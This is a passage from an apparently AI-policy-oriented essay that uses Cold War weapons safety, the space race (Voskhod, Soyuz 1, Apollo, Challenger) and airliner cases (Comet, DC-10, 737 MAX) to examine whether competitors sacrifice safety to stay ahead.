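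The physicists Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes reviewed the stockpile in 1990 at the request of Congress. Their report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), describes the Sandia system as relatively simple and inexpensive, but only 52% of American weapons had it.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1968 | The Pentagon sets its numerical safety standards |
| 1972 | Sandia develops the system of strong and weak links |
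| 1974 | Officials first raise concerns about a short-range missile, the SRAM-A, that bombers carry on alert |
| 1977 | The first bomb with the Sandia system enters service |
| 1979 | The first weapon with an explosive that resists fire and impact enters service |
| 1984 | Work begins on modifying older weapons |
| 1990 | 52% of the stockpile has the Sandia system and 25% has the safer explosive |

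Competing priorities caused most of the delay. Safety work competed with the production of new weapons for money, and officials often left old weapons unmodified because they expected to replace them soon. The standing committees that reviewed each weapon's safety always had a chairman from the service that would use it. The Pentagon's rule was "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", which gave those services ample grounds to object to safety measures.

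A fire on the runway could have spread the plutonium in the SRAM-A missile or even caused a nuclear explosion. The Air Force kept the missile on alert bombers for 16 years after the first warnings, until Defence Secretary Dick Cheney removed it in June 1990, soon after the problem became public.

The safer explosive has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it. In 1983, officials rejected it for the W88, the warhead of the new Trident II submarine missile. Using it would have forced the Navy to accept somewhat weaker warheads, about 10% less range, or seven warheads on a fully loaded missile instead of eight. A less explosive rocket fuel in the stage beside the warheads would have reduced the range by less than 4%, but officials rejected that too.

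The people who made these choices argued that Navy missiles spent their time at sea or at isolated bases, where an accident would threaten fewer people. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that in May 1990 Cheney defended the W88 as "a safe weapon when properly and safely deployed". But the Navy loaded the missiles onto submarines with the warheads already attached, and the physicists thought nobody had enough data to say how likely an accident was. New three-dimensional computer models had also shown that some warheads were more likely to explode by accident than designers had believed.

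The United States was far ahead, at least in number of warheads, when it set the standards in 1968, but it took 22 years to fit a cheap safety system to half of them. Retiring warheads eventually did more for safety than refitting them. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, published in 1995 by the Los Alamos Study Group, an advocacy group, credits retirements with resolving many of the panel's concerns.

### Biological weapons

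On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and do research only for defence, without asking any other country to do the same. In 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce (Tucker 2002, *A Farewell to Germs*).

The announcement followed a review that Nixon had ordered in the spring. His science advisers, the State Department and the Pentagon's civilian analysts contributed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of biological warfare.

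Critics of biological weapons thought they were hard to use. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, depend on the wind, and can spread to the attacker's own side. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, so it did not need to be able to retaliate with biological weapons.

Secret American trials had nevertheless shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale. According to *Biological warfare*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, American planners plausibly feared that hostile countries would acquire such weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb". On this account, Nixon wanted to persuade those countries that germs had little military use, a misleading claim. Another likely motive, according to the article, was the heavy criticism the United States faced for spraying herbicides in the Vietnam War.

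The United States had spent a fortune on nuclear weapons that few other countries could afford, and a cheap weapon of mass killing would have reduced that advantage. Renouncing biological weapons therefore helped protect the American lead in more important weapons. The National Security Archive points out that Nixon and Henry Kissinger did not mention the decision in their memoirs, so neither seems to have remembered it as a great sacrifice.

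Soviet leaders, by contrast, decided at about the same time to build a second generation of biological weapons, using genetic engineering to make germs better suited to war (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). A nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat did much of the work. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 but kept expanding the secret programme. In 1979, anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. The programme lasted until 1992, when the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, ordered it to stop.

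There is little evidence that the Soviet Union took advantage of American restraint, and the documents behind the Soviet decision remain secret. Zilinskas also describes a domestic motive: Soviet biology had fallen behind, and scientists who wanted money for genetic engineering could get it by promising the military new weapons.

Soviet leaders may also have doubted that the Americans had stopped. In the late 1960s, American intelligence ran a deception campaign that falsely implied the United States had a secret biological weapons programme. One double agent passed on the story that such work continued despite Nixon's announcement. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises this account by two historians of the Soviet programme, who call the campaign "a horrendous mistake". Nobody outside Russia knows how much the deception influenced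 Soviet leaders, but it makes the episode a poor test of whether a rival will follow an honest example.

### The withdrawals of 1991

In August 1991, a group of Soviet officials held President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home and tried to take power. The coup collapsed after three days, but the Soviet Union was breaking up, with thousands of small nuclear weapons spread across its republics. These included artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, which are easier to move and steal than large missiles, and U.S. officials worried about who would control them.

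On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would act without waiting for a treaty. He promised to:

- destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, about 2,100 artillery shells and missile warheads
- remove short-range nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines
- take its long-range bombers off alert, along with 450 older Minuteman missiles that were due for retirement
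- cancel several weapons in development, including a replacement for the SRAM-A.

Gorbachev answered eight days later, whereas the most recent treaty on long-range weapons had taken nine years to negotiate. He promised to destroy nuclear artillery shells, short-range missile warheads and nuclear mines, take short-range weapons off ships, and stand down about 500 long-range missiles. He also took bombers off alert, which changed little because they did not normally stand ready with weapons loaded. By May 1992, the short-range warheads in the other former Soviet republics were back in Russia.

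Bush made further cuts in January 1992 and stopped production of the W88 warhead. Safety concerns about the W88 had not halted production while the Soviet Union existed.

Fear that the Soviet Union would lose control of its warheads was a safety motive, and it set the timing of the American cuts. But some American officials already wanted to get rid of the weapons. A Joint Staff study had recommended scrapping nuclear artillery because it was expensive, troublesome and largely obsolete now that conventional weapons were so accurate, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, had wanted to remove nuclear cruise missiles from ships since the mid-1980s. Before the Soviet coup attempt, however, the Pentagon's policy staff, under Paul Wolfowitz, strongly opposed giving up the artillery shells.

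Neither government allowed the other to verify the cuts. American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises, and Russia still has many more short-range nuclear weapons than the United States. Bush accepted an unverified exchange in 1991 partly because he was glad to give up most of these weapons even if Moscow cheated.

### What made restraint possible

| Question | Test moratorium | Locks and safer warheads | Biological weapons | 1991 withdrawals |
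|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the United States ahead? | Yes | Far ahead in the 1960s, much less so by the late 1970s | Probably | Yes |
| Did it know? | Its science advisers thought so | Yes in the 1960s | Not reliably, since it knew little about Soviet work | Yes |
| What did it give up? | 34 months of tests | Money and some readiness | A whole class of weapons | Thousands of weapons and some readiness |
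| Was safety the reason? | Partly | Yes, along with control over allies | Partly | Largely |
| Was it free to refuse? | Yes, despite public pressure | Yes, and the services often did | Yes | Yes |
| What became of the lead? | It shrank in the largest bombs | The measures barely affected it | The Soviet Union took the lead in germs, with little effect on the wider balance | It grew as the rival collapsed |

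Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks people exaggerate how hard it is to hold a technology back. Her *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists valuable technologies that caution or ethics appear to have slowed, including nuclear and biological weapons, though she adds that "maybe these just aren't useful".

Her doubt fits biological weapons and nuclear artillery, which American leaders thought they could do without. The testing moratorium was a greater sacrifice, but the United States had a large stockpile and Eisenhower expected the pause to favour it. In 1991, the Soviet Union was collapsing. In none of these cases did the United States knowingly give up something its military considered essential while a strong rival was close behind.

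Still, the value of a weapon is partly a matter of opinion. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep biological weapons, Wolfowitz's staff wanted to keep nuclear artillery, and the Soviet government thought biological weapons were worth a vast secret programme. In both American cases, a president had to decide that the country could manage without the weapon. When presidents left the decision to the services, as with the W88 warhead, the services would not accept even a 4% loss of range for safety.

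## The space race, 1957 to 1986

The United States led in nuclear weapons for most of the Cold War, but it started the space race behind. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, which fed American fears of a missile gap, and put the first person, Yuri Gagarin, into orbit in April 1961. Early spaceflight therefore shows how the Soviet Union behaved when it was ahead. The danger also differed from that of nuclear weapons, because a failed flight could kill its crew and set back its own programme but did not harm the rival.

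### Three men in a one-man capsule

By 1963, six Soviet cosmonauts had flown, each alone in a Vostok capsule. The next spacecraft, Soyuz, would be able to change orbit and dock, but it was late and short of money. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer of Soviet spacecraft, planned to fill the gap with four longer Vostok flights. The first would carry a dog, to test the effects of radiation and weightlessness before cosmonauts faced more of either.

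In February 1964, Korolev received an order to put three men in the capsule instead. Nikolai Kamanin, the Air Force general who oversaw cosmonaut training, wrote in his diary that the order was given because Soyuz would not fly that year and the Americans might overtake the Soviet Union with their new spacecraft (quoted in Siddiqi 2000, *Challenge to Apollo*). The American spacecraft closest to flying was Gemini, which would carry two astronauts and could change orbit.

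It is still unclear who thought of the idea. Korolev's deputy, Vasily Mishin, remembered a phone call from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, but Khrushchev's son said the plan was Korolev's own. Siddiqi thinks somebody in the party or government probably gave the order, but doubts the evidence is strong enough to say it was Khrushchev. Korolev was unhappy about the plan at first, but he also badly wanted to beat the Americans.

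Three men in pressure suits would not fit in the capsule. Konstantin Feoktistov, one of Korolev's engineers, proposed leaving out the suits and the ejection seats. The new craft, Voskhod, therefore gave its crew much less protection.

| Event | Vostok, one man | Voskhod, three men |
|---|---|---|
| The rocket fails just after launch | The cosmonaut can eject | The crew has no escape for roughly the first 25 to 44 seconds |
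| The cabin loses its air | The suit protects him | Nothing protects the crew |
| The braking rocket fails in orbit | He can wait for the capsule to sink back to Earth | The crew has supplies for only a day, so engineers added a second braking rocket |
| The capsule nears the ground | He ejects and lands by his own parachute | The crew stays inside, and a small rocket softens the landing |

Feoktistov recalled that the engineers called the plan unsafe and wanted to wait for Soyuz. Korolev won them over by promising one of the three seats to an engineer, and Feoktistov got it. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the engineers also trusted the cabin to hold its air because life support had worked almost perfectly on the Vostok flights. The Air Force strongly opposed flying without suits.

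Korolev acted on some warnings. In September 1964, his team tested the landing system by dropping a used Vostok capsule from an aircraft, because it had no Voskhod to spare. The parachute hatch failed to open and the capsule crashed. Korolev postponed the launch while engineers redesigned the circuit that released the hatch. A second drop succeeded on 5 October, and an uncrewed Voskhod went into orbit the next day. Voskhod 1 launched on 12 October, carrying Feoktistov, the pilot Vladimir Komarov and the doctor Boris Yegorov on a one-day flight. Siddiqi thinks the work was less hurried than Western historians have usually described, because Korolev's bureau had already planned many of the changes for the longer Vostok flights.

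The Soviet Union launched its first Voskhod crew five months before the first Gemini crew flew. In March 1965, days before that Gemini flight, a cosmonaut on the second Voskhod made the first spacewalk. But the Voskhod flights did little to prepare for more difficult missions, and Siddiqi judges that they set the Soviet crewed programme back about two years by diverting effort from Soyuz. Some of that delay would have happened anyway, because the government had promised only 30 million of the 80 million roubles Korolev needed for the first four Soyuz craft. Still, Soviet leaders had pursued public firsts at the expense of their lead in spacecraft capability. No Soviet crew flew for two years after the second Voskhod flight, while American astronauts flew ten Gemini missions and learned to dock in orbit.

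### Soyuz 1

By early 1967, the Soviet Union was behind. Korolev had died, and three uncrewed Soyuz test flights had failed under his successor, Mishin. The first craft could not align itself for reentry and blew up. The second never left the ground, and an explosion destroyed the launch pad. The third came back with a hole in its heat shield and sank in a lake.

The cautious next step was another uncrewed test. Instead, Mishin asked the people responsible for each system whether it was ready for a crew, and most said yes, according to Siddiqi's *Fifty years later* in The Space Review. The plan was for two Soyuz craft to dock, which no Soviet spacecraft had yet done, and for two cosmonauts to climb from one to the other through open space. At least three officials objected at different stages, but the majority overruled them. Nine days before the launch, managers reported at least 101 faults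 in the two craft. The next day, Kamanin wrote in his diary that he was not fully confident of success but saw no strong enough reason to object.

Komarov took off alone on 23 April. One solar panel stayed folded and the sensors he needed to aim the craft did not work properly, so mission control cancelled the second launch and told him to come home. On the way down, his main parachute jammed in its container and the reserve tangled. The capsule hit the ground at 40 metres per second, killing him.

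Investigators concluded that air pressure in the cabin had squeezed the parachute container once its lid came off. The three test flights had not revealed this because the first craft blew up before re-entry, the second never reached space, and the hole in the third had let the pressure even out. Four drop tests had not revealed it either. Another uncrewed flight with an intact cabin might have revealed it, since both craft built for the mission apparently had the same defect. Siddiqi writes in The Space Review that if the second of these had flown as planned, all four cosmonauts would almost certainly have died.

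He blames the two-year gap since the last Soviet crew, the approach of May Day and the fiftieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution, and a system that discouraged dissent. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Dmitry Ustinov, the party official who oversaw the rocket industry, also reportedly pressed Mishin to fly before a summit of communist leaders. Mishin later complained of constant shouting from his superiors, but denied that it had made anyone approve a system they did not trust.

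The Soviet Union could have run another test without the Americans beating it to anything, because a fire had killed three astronauts in January 1967 and grounded the American programme. In March, Kamanin told Warsaw Radio that haste had caused their deaths and that the Soviet Union was in no such hurry. Soviet officials could not know how long the Americans would need, but they had at least some months to spare. The dates of the Soviet anniversaries, however, were fixed regardless of what the Americans did.

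The book *Starman* tells a popular but disputed version of the story that is much darker. In it, Gagarin and other experts find 203 faults in Soyuz and write a memo that nobody dares to pass on. Komarov then flies, expecting to die, to save Gagarin, his backup. IFLScience's *The Last Transmission of Cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov* describes the claims about the memo as heavily disputed. In OpenMind's *The Hero of Soyuz 1 Between Myth and Reality*, Siddiqi says he knows of no reliable evidence that Gagarin complained, and he thinks the cosmonauts expected a high risk but not a fatal flight. Komarov sounds calm in recordings of his conversations with the ground. The book was defended in SpaceNews as probably containing mistakes but being right about the political pressure.

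The better-supported account is also more useful for judging other races. Most of the people who approved Soyuz 1 expected the cosmonaut to survive. They had persuaded themselves that the remaining faults were acceptable, much as a capable laggard does in the model by Stafford and colleagues.

Korolev had taken a similar gamble with the N1, the Soviet Moon rocket. According to Siddiqi, Korolev's bureau chose not to build a ground test stand for the complete 24-engine first stage. The main reason was money, but Korolev also could not accept flying much later than the American Saturn V. The N1 failed on all four of its launches, between 1969 and 1972.

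### The Apollo fire

On 27 January 1967, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing the countdown for the first crewed flight of Apollo, the American Moon programme. They sat in a sealed cabin full of pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure. A fire broke out, probably from an electrical arc, and spread quickly along nylon netting and Velcro.

The hatch opened inwards and took at least 90 seconds to remove. Pressure from the fire held it shut until the cabin burst, about 15 seconds after the crew reported the flames. In a report published by NASA, the American space agency, investigators estimated that the air was lethal some ten seconds later. Rescuers needed about five minutes to open all the hatches.

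NASA's review board called the test conditions "extremely hazardous", but neither the agency nor its contractor, North American Aviation, had classed the test as dangerous. *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), a report by the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences, found no explanation for this except complacency. Earlier American spacecraft had used pure oxygen for hundreds of hours without a fire. NASA had also paid for research on oxygen fires, yet hundreds of trained people, including the astronauts, failed to see that it applied to the Apollo cabin.

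Some of the worst features of the design came from attempts to avoid other dangers. NASA had considered a quick-opening hatch but feared it might open by accident in space. It left out a fire extinguisher partly because its fumes could poison the crew.

The programme also showed signs of haste. The launch was weeks away, and engineers were changing the test procedures at the last minute without recording the changes, though the board concluded that these changes had not contributed to the fire. The wiring was poor, and investigators found a wrench socket left in the spacecraft. North American had a history of missed schedules and high costs. People in a hurry have less time to question their habits, but the evidence points more to false confidence than to a decision to accept a known danger for speed.

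NASA fitted a quick-opening hatch, sharply restricted flammable materials and made it possible to fill the cabin with air on the launch pad. It also set up a flight safety office independent of the programme's managers. It kept pure oxygen for flight, at about a third of normal air pressure, because a mixture of gases had its own risks.

No American crew flew until Apollo 7 in October 1968, more than 20 months after the fire. NASA had to pause, since it could not have put astronauts in the old cabin after three had died in it. But it still chose how much to redesign, and it made more changes than fixing the hatch and the wiring required.

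The pause shortened the United States' lead by much less than 20 months. Komarov's death stopped Soviet crewed flights too, and the next cosmonaut did not fly until two weeks after Apollo 7 took off. Meanwhile, NASA kept running uncrewed tests of its rockets and the lunar module, the craft that would land on the Moon. The lunar module was behind schedule, so resuming crewed flights sooner would not necessarily have brought an earlier landing. However, the stricter rules on materials may have caused some of that delay.

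### Apollo 8

NASA had planned to test the lunar module with a crew in Earth orbit at the end of 1968. The module reached the launch site in June with so many defects that it would not be ready until early 1969. On 9 August, George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft, proposed to the heads of NASA's spaceflight centres that the next crew go to the Moon without it. They saw no technical obstacle that would rule it out, according to NASA's *50 Years Ago*.

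It was a bold plan. No crew had yet flown in the redesigned Apollo spacecraft or on the Saturn V rocket, which had vibrated badly along its length on its last test. Nobody had left low Earth orbit. Without a lunar module, the crew would have only one engine able to bring them home from lunar orbit.

NASA reduced some of these risks before committing. Low kept the idea quiet while he waited for engineers to solve the shaking problem, according to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the programme. The agency made its final decision in November, after Apollo 7 flew successfully.

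Participants' accounts differ from the documents on how much the Soviet Union influenced the decision to change Apollo 8's mission. Frank Borman, who commanded the flight, wrote in 1988 that his superior had told him of CIA information about a Soviet flight around the Moon before the end of 1968. In Smithsonian Magazine's *To Boldly Go*, he calls this the reason for the change. The CIA was briefing NASA's head, James Webb, about Soviet plans. But according to an article in The Space Review, neither the official NASA records of the decision nor Low's diary mentions those plans.

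According to a NASA chronology on Apollo Explorer, Low's main concern was meeting President Kennedy's deadline for a Moon landing before the end of the decade. Low thought NASA could meet it only if the third Saturn V flew in 1968.

Papers from 1968 would usually be better evidence than a memoir written twenty years later, but they are weaker here because officials had good reason to keep secret intelligence out of ordinary files. Kennedy had also set the deadline in 1961 to beat the Soviet Union, so the rivalry was shaping NASA's decisions even if nobody mentioned it at the meetings. Most likely, the lunar module's delay gave Low the idea, the deadline was his reason for pursuing it, and the intelligence made senior officials more willing to agree.

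The Soviet Union was testing Zond, a spacecraft designed to take cosmonauts around the Moon without landing. In Audioboom's *The Failure of the Soviet Zond Program*, the spaceflight writer Bob Zimmerman says that faults on two uncrewed Zond flights in late 1968, including a loss of cabin air, led the Soviets to cancel a crewed flight planned for December. If he is right, the Soviet Union held back for safety twenty months after Soyuz 1, even though it was behind in the race and had a chance to send the first crew around the Moon.

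Apollo 8 orbited the Moon in December 1968, and Apollo 11 landed on it in July 1969. The United States was already well ahead in almost everything a landing required when it chose the riskier flight for Apollo 8. It was trying to extend its lead, although it did more testing beforehand than Mishin had allowed for Soyuz 1.

### Challenger

After 1969, no other country was close to landing people on the Moon, but NASA still seems to have been hasty, which suggests that rivals were not the main cause. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the O-rings, the rubber seals in a joint of one of its booster rockets.

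The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, found that NASA was trying to fly more often than its people and equipment could manage. The agency had once hoped to launch a shuttle every week. In 1985, it flew nine missions, which already strained the system, and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. It scheduled 15 for 1986.

The target came from a promise that the shuttle would make spaceflight routine and cheap. If a fleet costs $1.2 billion a year however often it flies, each flight has to cover $50 million at 24 flights a year, but about $133 million at nine. Every delay therefore made the shuttle look more like a failure. President Reagan had also made it the country's main launcher for military and civilian government missions. Companies were paying NASA to carry their satellites too, and NASA still had a rival for that business in Europe's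 Ariane rocket.

The schedule reduced safety in ways that were easy to overlook:

- NASA put off buying spare parts to save money. Technicians took 45 of the roughly 300 parts Challenger needed before its last flight from other shuttles, and each removal created a chance of damage.
- Some launch-site workers put in 72 hours a week or more. Investigators named fatigue as a major factor in a serious incident during a launch attempt three weeks before the accident.
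- Managers held Challenger's readiness review while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days after the review, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring on that earlier flight.

The decision to launch on a cold morning had a more immediate cause. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12°C). Their managers overruled them, and the officials who gave the final approval did not know about this advice or the engineers' continuing objections. The commission thought these officials would probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts. It found no evidence that the White House or anyone else outside NASA had pressed them to launch.

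Schedule pressure on the shuttle came from within the programme, through budgets, customers and NASA's pride in never turning down a challenge. James Beggs, then NASA's head, told Congress in 1982 that safety was a primary objective. Sixteen months later, he argued for starting work on a space station because the shuttle was "now operational", a term that implied routine service although the vehicle was still experimental.

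NASA also had a deadline for launching two spacecraft towards Jupiter. If it missed the alignment of the planets in May 1986, it would have to wait about a year. Both spacecraft needed Centaur, a booster full of highly volatile fuel that would be carried in the shuttle's cargo bay. Safety reviewers still had serious concerns, but NASA had granted several waivers and left planned safety improvements off the first two Centaurs to save time. After the Challenger disaster, it set aside more than $75 million to add those improvements, then decided not to fly Centaur on the shuttle.

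## Aircraft makers and airlines, 1949 to 2020

The first company to sell a new kind of airliner can keep its customers for decades, because airlines that have trained their pilots and mechanics on one type are slow to switch. But a crash can drive those customers away, so the leading maker has a commercial reason to be careful, which the builders of bombs and missiles did not have.

### The Comet

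The British company de Havilland built only military aircraft during the Second World War. When it returned to airliners, it decided to build a jet to get ahead of its competitors. Its Comet first flew on 27 July 1949, and on 2 May 1952 it began the world's first scheduled jet passenger service, for the state airline BOAC. The Boeing 707 did not enter service until October 1958.

To carry a useful load far enough, the Comet had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners. The air there is too thin to breathe, so the cabin pressure had to be kept about 8¼ pounds per square inch above the pressure outside, a difference 50 percent greater than in most airliners. Every flight raised and then lowered the cabin pressure. Metal that easily holds a load once may crack if loaded thousands of times, which engineers call fatigue. The stress is greatest at the corners of openings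 such as windows, where a crack can start and grow a little on each flight until the cabin bursts.

De Havilland tested the cabin more severely than the law required, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry* (1955). British rules called for a cabin designed to hold twice its working pressure. De Havilland designed the cabin to hold two and a half times its working pressure and tested it to twice that working pressure. The company believed that a cabin that survived this test undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service, and the Air Registration Board, which certified British airliners, agreed.

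Engineers began to doubt this in mid-1952, just after the Comet entered service. De Havilland then ran a long fatigue test, which gave a falsely reassuring result.

| Test | What engineers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nose section, before service | About 30 loads above working pressure, some to twice that pressure, and 2,000 slightly above it | No failure |
| The same nose section, 1953 | About 16,000 loads at working pressure | The skin failed at a window corner after some 18,000 loads in all |
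| A complete Comet that had made 1,230 flights, 1954 | Simulated flights in a water tank | The cabin failed at a window corner after 3,060 flights, real and simulated |

The earlier loading to twice the working pressure probably explains much of the difference. It had permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, which relieved the stress there and made the nose section last longer than a new cabin would. De Havilland's chief structural engineer knew this could happen, but he thought the result was safe to rely on because no Comet had yet made more than about 800 flights and the nose section had survived over twenty times as many loads.

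On 10 January 1954, a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC immediately suspended its Comet passenger flights, although the government had not withdrawn the aircraft's certificate. A committee from the airline, the maker and the Air Registration Board considered possible causes including vibrating control surfaces and weak window panels. It thought fire was the most likely cause and ordered many modifications, but it did not suspect the cabin's main structure. The Air Safety Board, which advised the minister, admitted that nobody had found a satisfactory explanation, but it recommended returning the Comet to service because "everything humanly possible" had been done.

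Comets began carrying passengers again on 23 March. Sixteen days later, a second Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. BOAC stopped its flights again, and this time the minister withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

Government engineers at Farnborough then tested a whole cabin under water, because a cabin full of compressed air would have exploded with the force of a 500-pound bomb. The cabin failed much sooner than de Havilland expected. The stress at the window corner was probably over 40,000 pounds per square inch, in metal that breaks at about 65,000. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but that was an average over two or three inches of skin. The two lost aircraft had made only 1,290 and 900 flights, but the fatigue lives of supposedly identical structures can differ by a factor of nine. The court concluded that fatigue had destroyed the Elba aircraft and thought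 the same cause possible at Naples, where nobody could salvage the wreckage (Hansard, 1955).

The court blamed nobody, because de Havilland had followed what engineers then regarded as good practice. It also made clear that de Havilland could have learned more about the stress around the windows by calculating it with existing methods or measuring it with more strain gauges. The company's test sections had stiff walls at their open ends, which changed the stress near the windows. The original design is therefore mainly a case of ignorance, shared by the maker and its regulator.

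The return to service in March 1954 is harder to excuse. The officials who approved it knew they had not found the cause, and the 707 was more than four years from service. They did not expect the Navy to recover much more wreckage, so waiting for it seemed pointless. But the decisive test did not require wreckage. The director at Farnborough ordered it ten days after the second crash, and it began in early June. BOAC gave up part of the British lead for safety when it stopped flying the Comet in January, but it resumed flights before finding out what was wrong.

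A redesigned Comet began transatlantic flights in October 1958, three weeks before the 707. By then de Havilland had lost nearly all of its lead, and the larger 707 soon took most of the market. The grounding only partly explains this, because the first Comets were small and Boeing had flown its own jet prototype in July 1954. Boeing and its American rival Douglas also learned from the Comet's failure without having such a failure themselves. John Cunningham, de Havilland's chief test pilot, later recalled their representatives saying that if it had not happened to de Havilland, it would have happened to one of them.

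### The DC-10 and the L-1011

By 1970, two American companies were building very similar three-engine wide-body jets, the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 and the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar. The Boeing 747 was already well established, and the market had room for only one of the two new jets, according to Fielder in *DC-10 Case*. The DC-10 entered service in August 1971, about eight months before the L-1011.

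The DC-10 had a dangerous cargo door. It opened outwards, so latches had to hold it shut against the pressure inside. A worker could close the outer handle when the latches were only partly engaged, and the warning light in the cockpit could still go out. If the door then blew open in flight, the hold would lose its air at once, and the pressure in the passenger cabin above would push down the floor, which contained the cables that controlled the tail.

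A DC-10 cargo door blew off during certification tests in 1970, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*. On 12 June 1972, another blew off an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the floor collapsed and damaged the controls, but the aircraft was lightly loaded and the crew landed it by varying the engine thrust. All 67 people aboard survived.

American accident investigators recommended a lock that could not appear closed when it wasn't, and a way to relieve the pressure on the floor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, could have made changes compulsory with an airworthiness directive. The FAA acknowledges in its own history of the case that it drafted one but did not release it. McDonnell Douglas had proposed instead to send out service bulletins, which airlines had no legal duty to follow. MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981* describes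 this arrangement as a gentlemen's agreement between John Shaffer, the head of the FAA, and Jackson McGowen, who ran the company's aircraft division.

Fielder attributes the agreement to the rivalry with Lockheed, since a public order would have drawn attention to the fault and helped Lockheed's L-1011. The law at the time also required the FAA to promote the aviation industry, in addition to keeping it safe.

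Two weeks after the Windsor accident, a senior engineer at Convair, the subcontractor that built the doors, wrote a memo to his superiors. The engineer, Dan Applegate, thought it inevitable that more doors would open in the next twenty years, and wrote that he "would expect this to usually result in the loss of the airplane." He wanted Convair to press McDonnell Douglas for a better fix. Under the contract, however, Convair had to object to the design before production or pay for later changes itself. Convair's managers did not pass on the warning.

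On 3 March 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its cargo door soon after leaving Paris. The floor collapsed, and the crash killed all 346 people on board. Factory records wrongly showed that workers had fitted a support plate meant to stop anyone from forcing the handle shut. The French investigators wrote that the danger had been evident since the Windsor accident in June 1972, and recommended mandatory orders for serious risks "whatever the financial repercussions". According to the US Department of State's *Visit of FAA DC-10 Experts* (1974), FAA officials conceded to their Turkish counterparts that April that the door changes should have been compulsory. The FAA's *AD 74-08-04* (1975) made them compulsory. Before the next flight, it required work that a bulletin had described on 19 June 1972, a week after the Windsor accident.

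McDonnell Douglas was ahead, knew of the danger for 21 months, and used its influence to avoid a public order. The rivalry probably explains that decision better than it explains the crash as a whole, since the missing plate was a factory error and Convair kept quiet because of its contract. Fielder also suspects complacency, because Douglas had dominated the airliner business from the 1930s to the 1950s. Many airlines did make the voluntary changes.

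Lockheed's aircraft was in some ways better protected. It had four separate hydraulic systems, one with a valve that could stop a leak near the tail engine, while the DC-10 had three and no such valve. In 1989, a DC-10's tail engine broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems. The plane crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, and 111 of the 296 people on board died.

Lockheed sold only about 250 TriStars, against 386 DC-10s. It lost some $2.5 billion and stopped making airliners in the 1980s. The TriStar was late mainly because Rolls-Royce, which made its engines, went bankrupt in February 1971. Like Larkfield's wait for its motors, the delay was not a choice made for safety. Lockheed's losses are therefore not evidence that being more careful hurt its sales, and they can't be used to estimate what a deliberate delay would have cost. McDonnell Douglas did not prosper for long either, and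 merged with Boeing in 1997.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul jet with engines that burned about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. In July 2011, American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy 260 jets from Airbus. Within weeks, Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. The resulting 737 MAX entered service in May 2017, over a year after the A320neo.

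The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down if a sensor measured too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single fault could make it push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight.

Boeing had also promised airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need simulator training for the MAX. It agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. This gave Boeing a strong reason to make MCAS seem minor, and the pilots' manuals did not describe it. Faulty readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

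In September 2020, the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published a report on how Boeing designed the MAX and the FAA certified it. They concluded that competition with the A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs and protect the schedule. The staff cited company records from 2013 in which employees worried that calling MCAS a new function would mean more certification work and training. They also found that one Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result catastrophic, and that Boeing did not give the FAA that finding.

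The committee's staff wrote with hindsight, but the contract and the internal messages date from before the crashes. Boeing was close behind a rival and able to catch up. The model by Stafford and colleagues predicts the most corner-cutting in that position.

Boeing and the FAA also kept the MAX flying after the first crash, although they knew that MCAS was involved. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency relied on a warning to pilots while Boeing rewrote the software. After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the MAX, for 20 months in the United States. The grounding cost Boeing around $20 billion, far more than it could have lost on the Southwest discount.

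### Do profitable airlines have fewer accidents?

Airlines decide every year how much to spend on maintenance, training and newer aircraft, and there are enough airlines to compare statistically. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether carriers with higher profit margins had fewer accidents. A high profit margin differs from a lead over a rival, but it too may reduce the pressure to skimp on safety.

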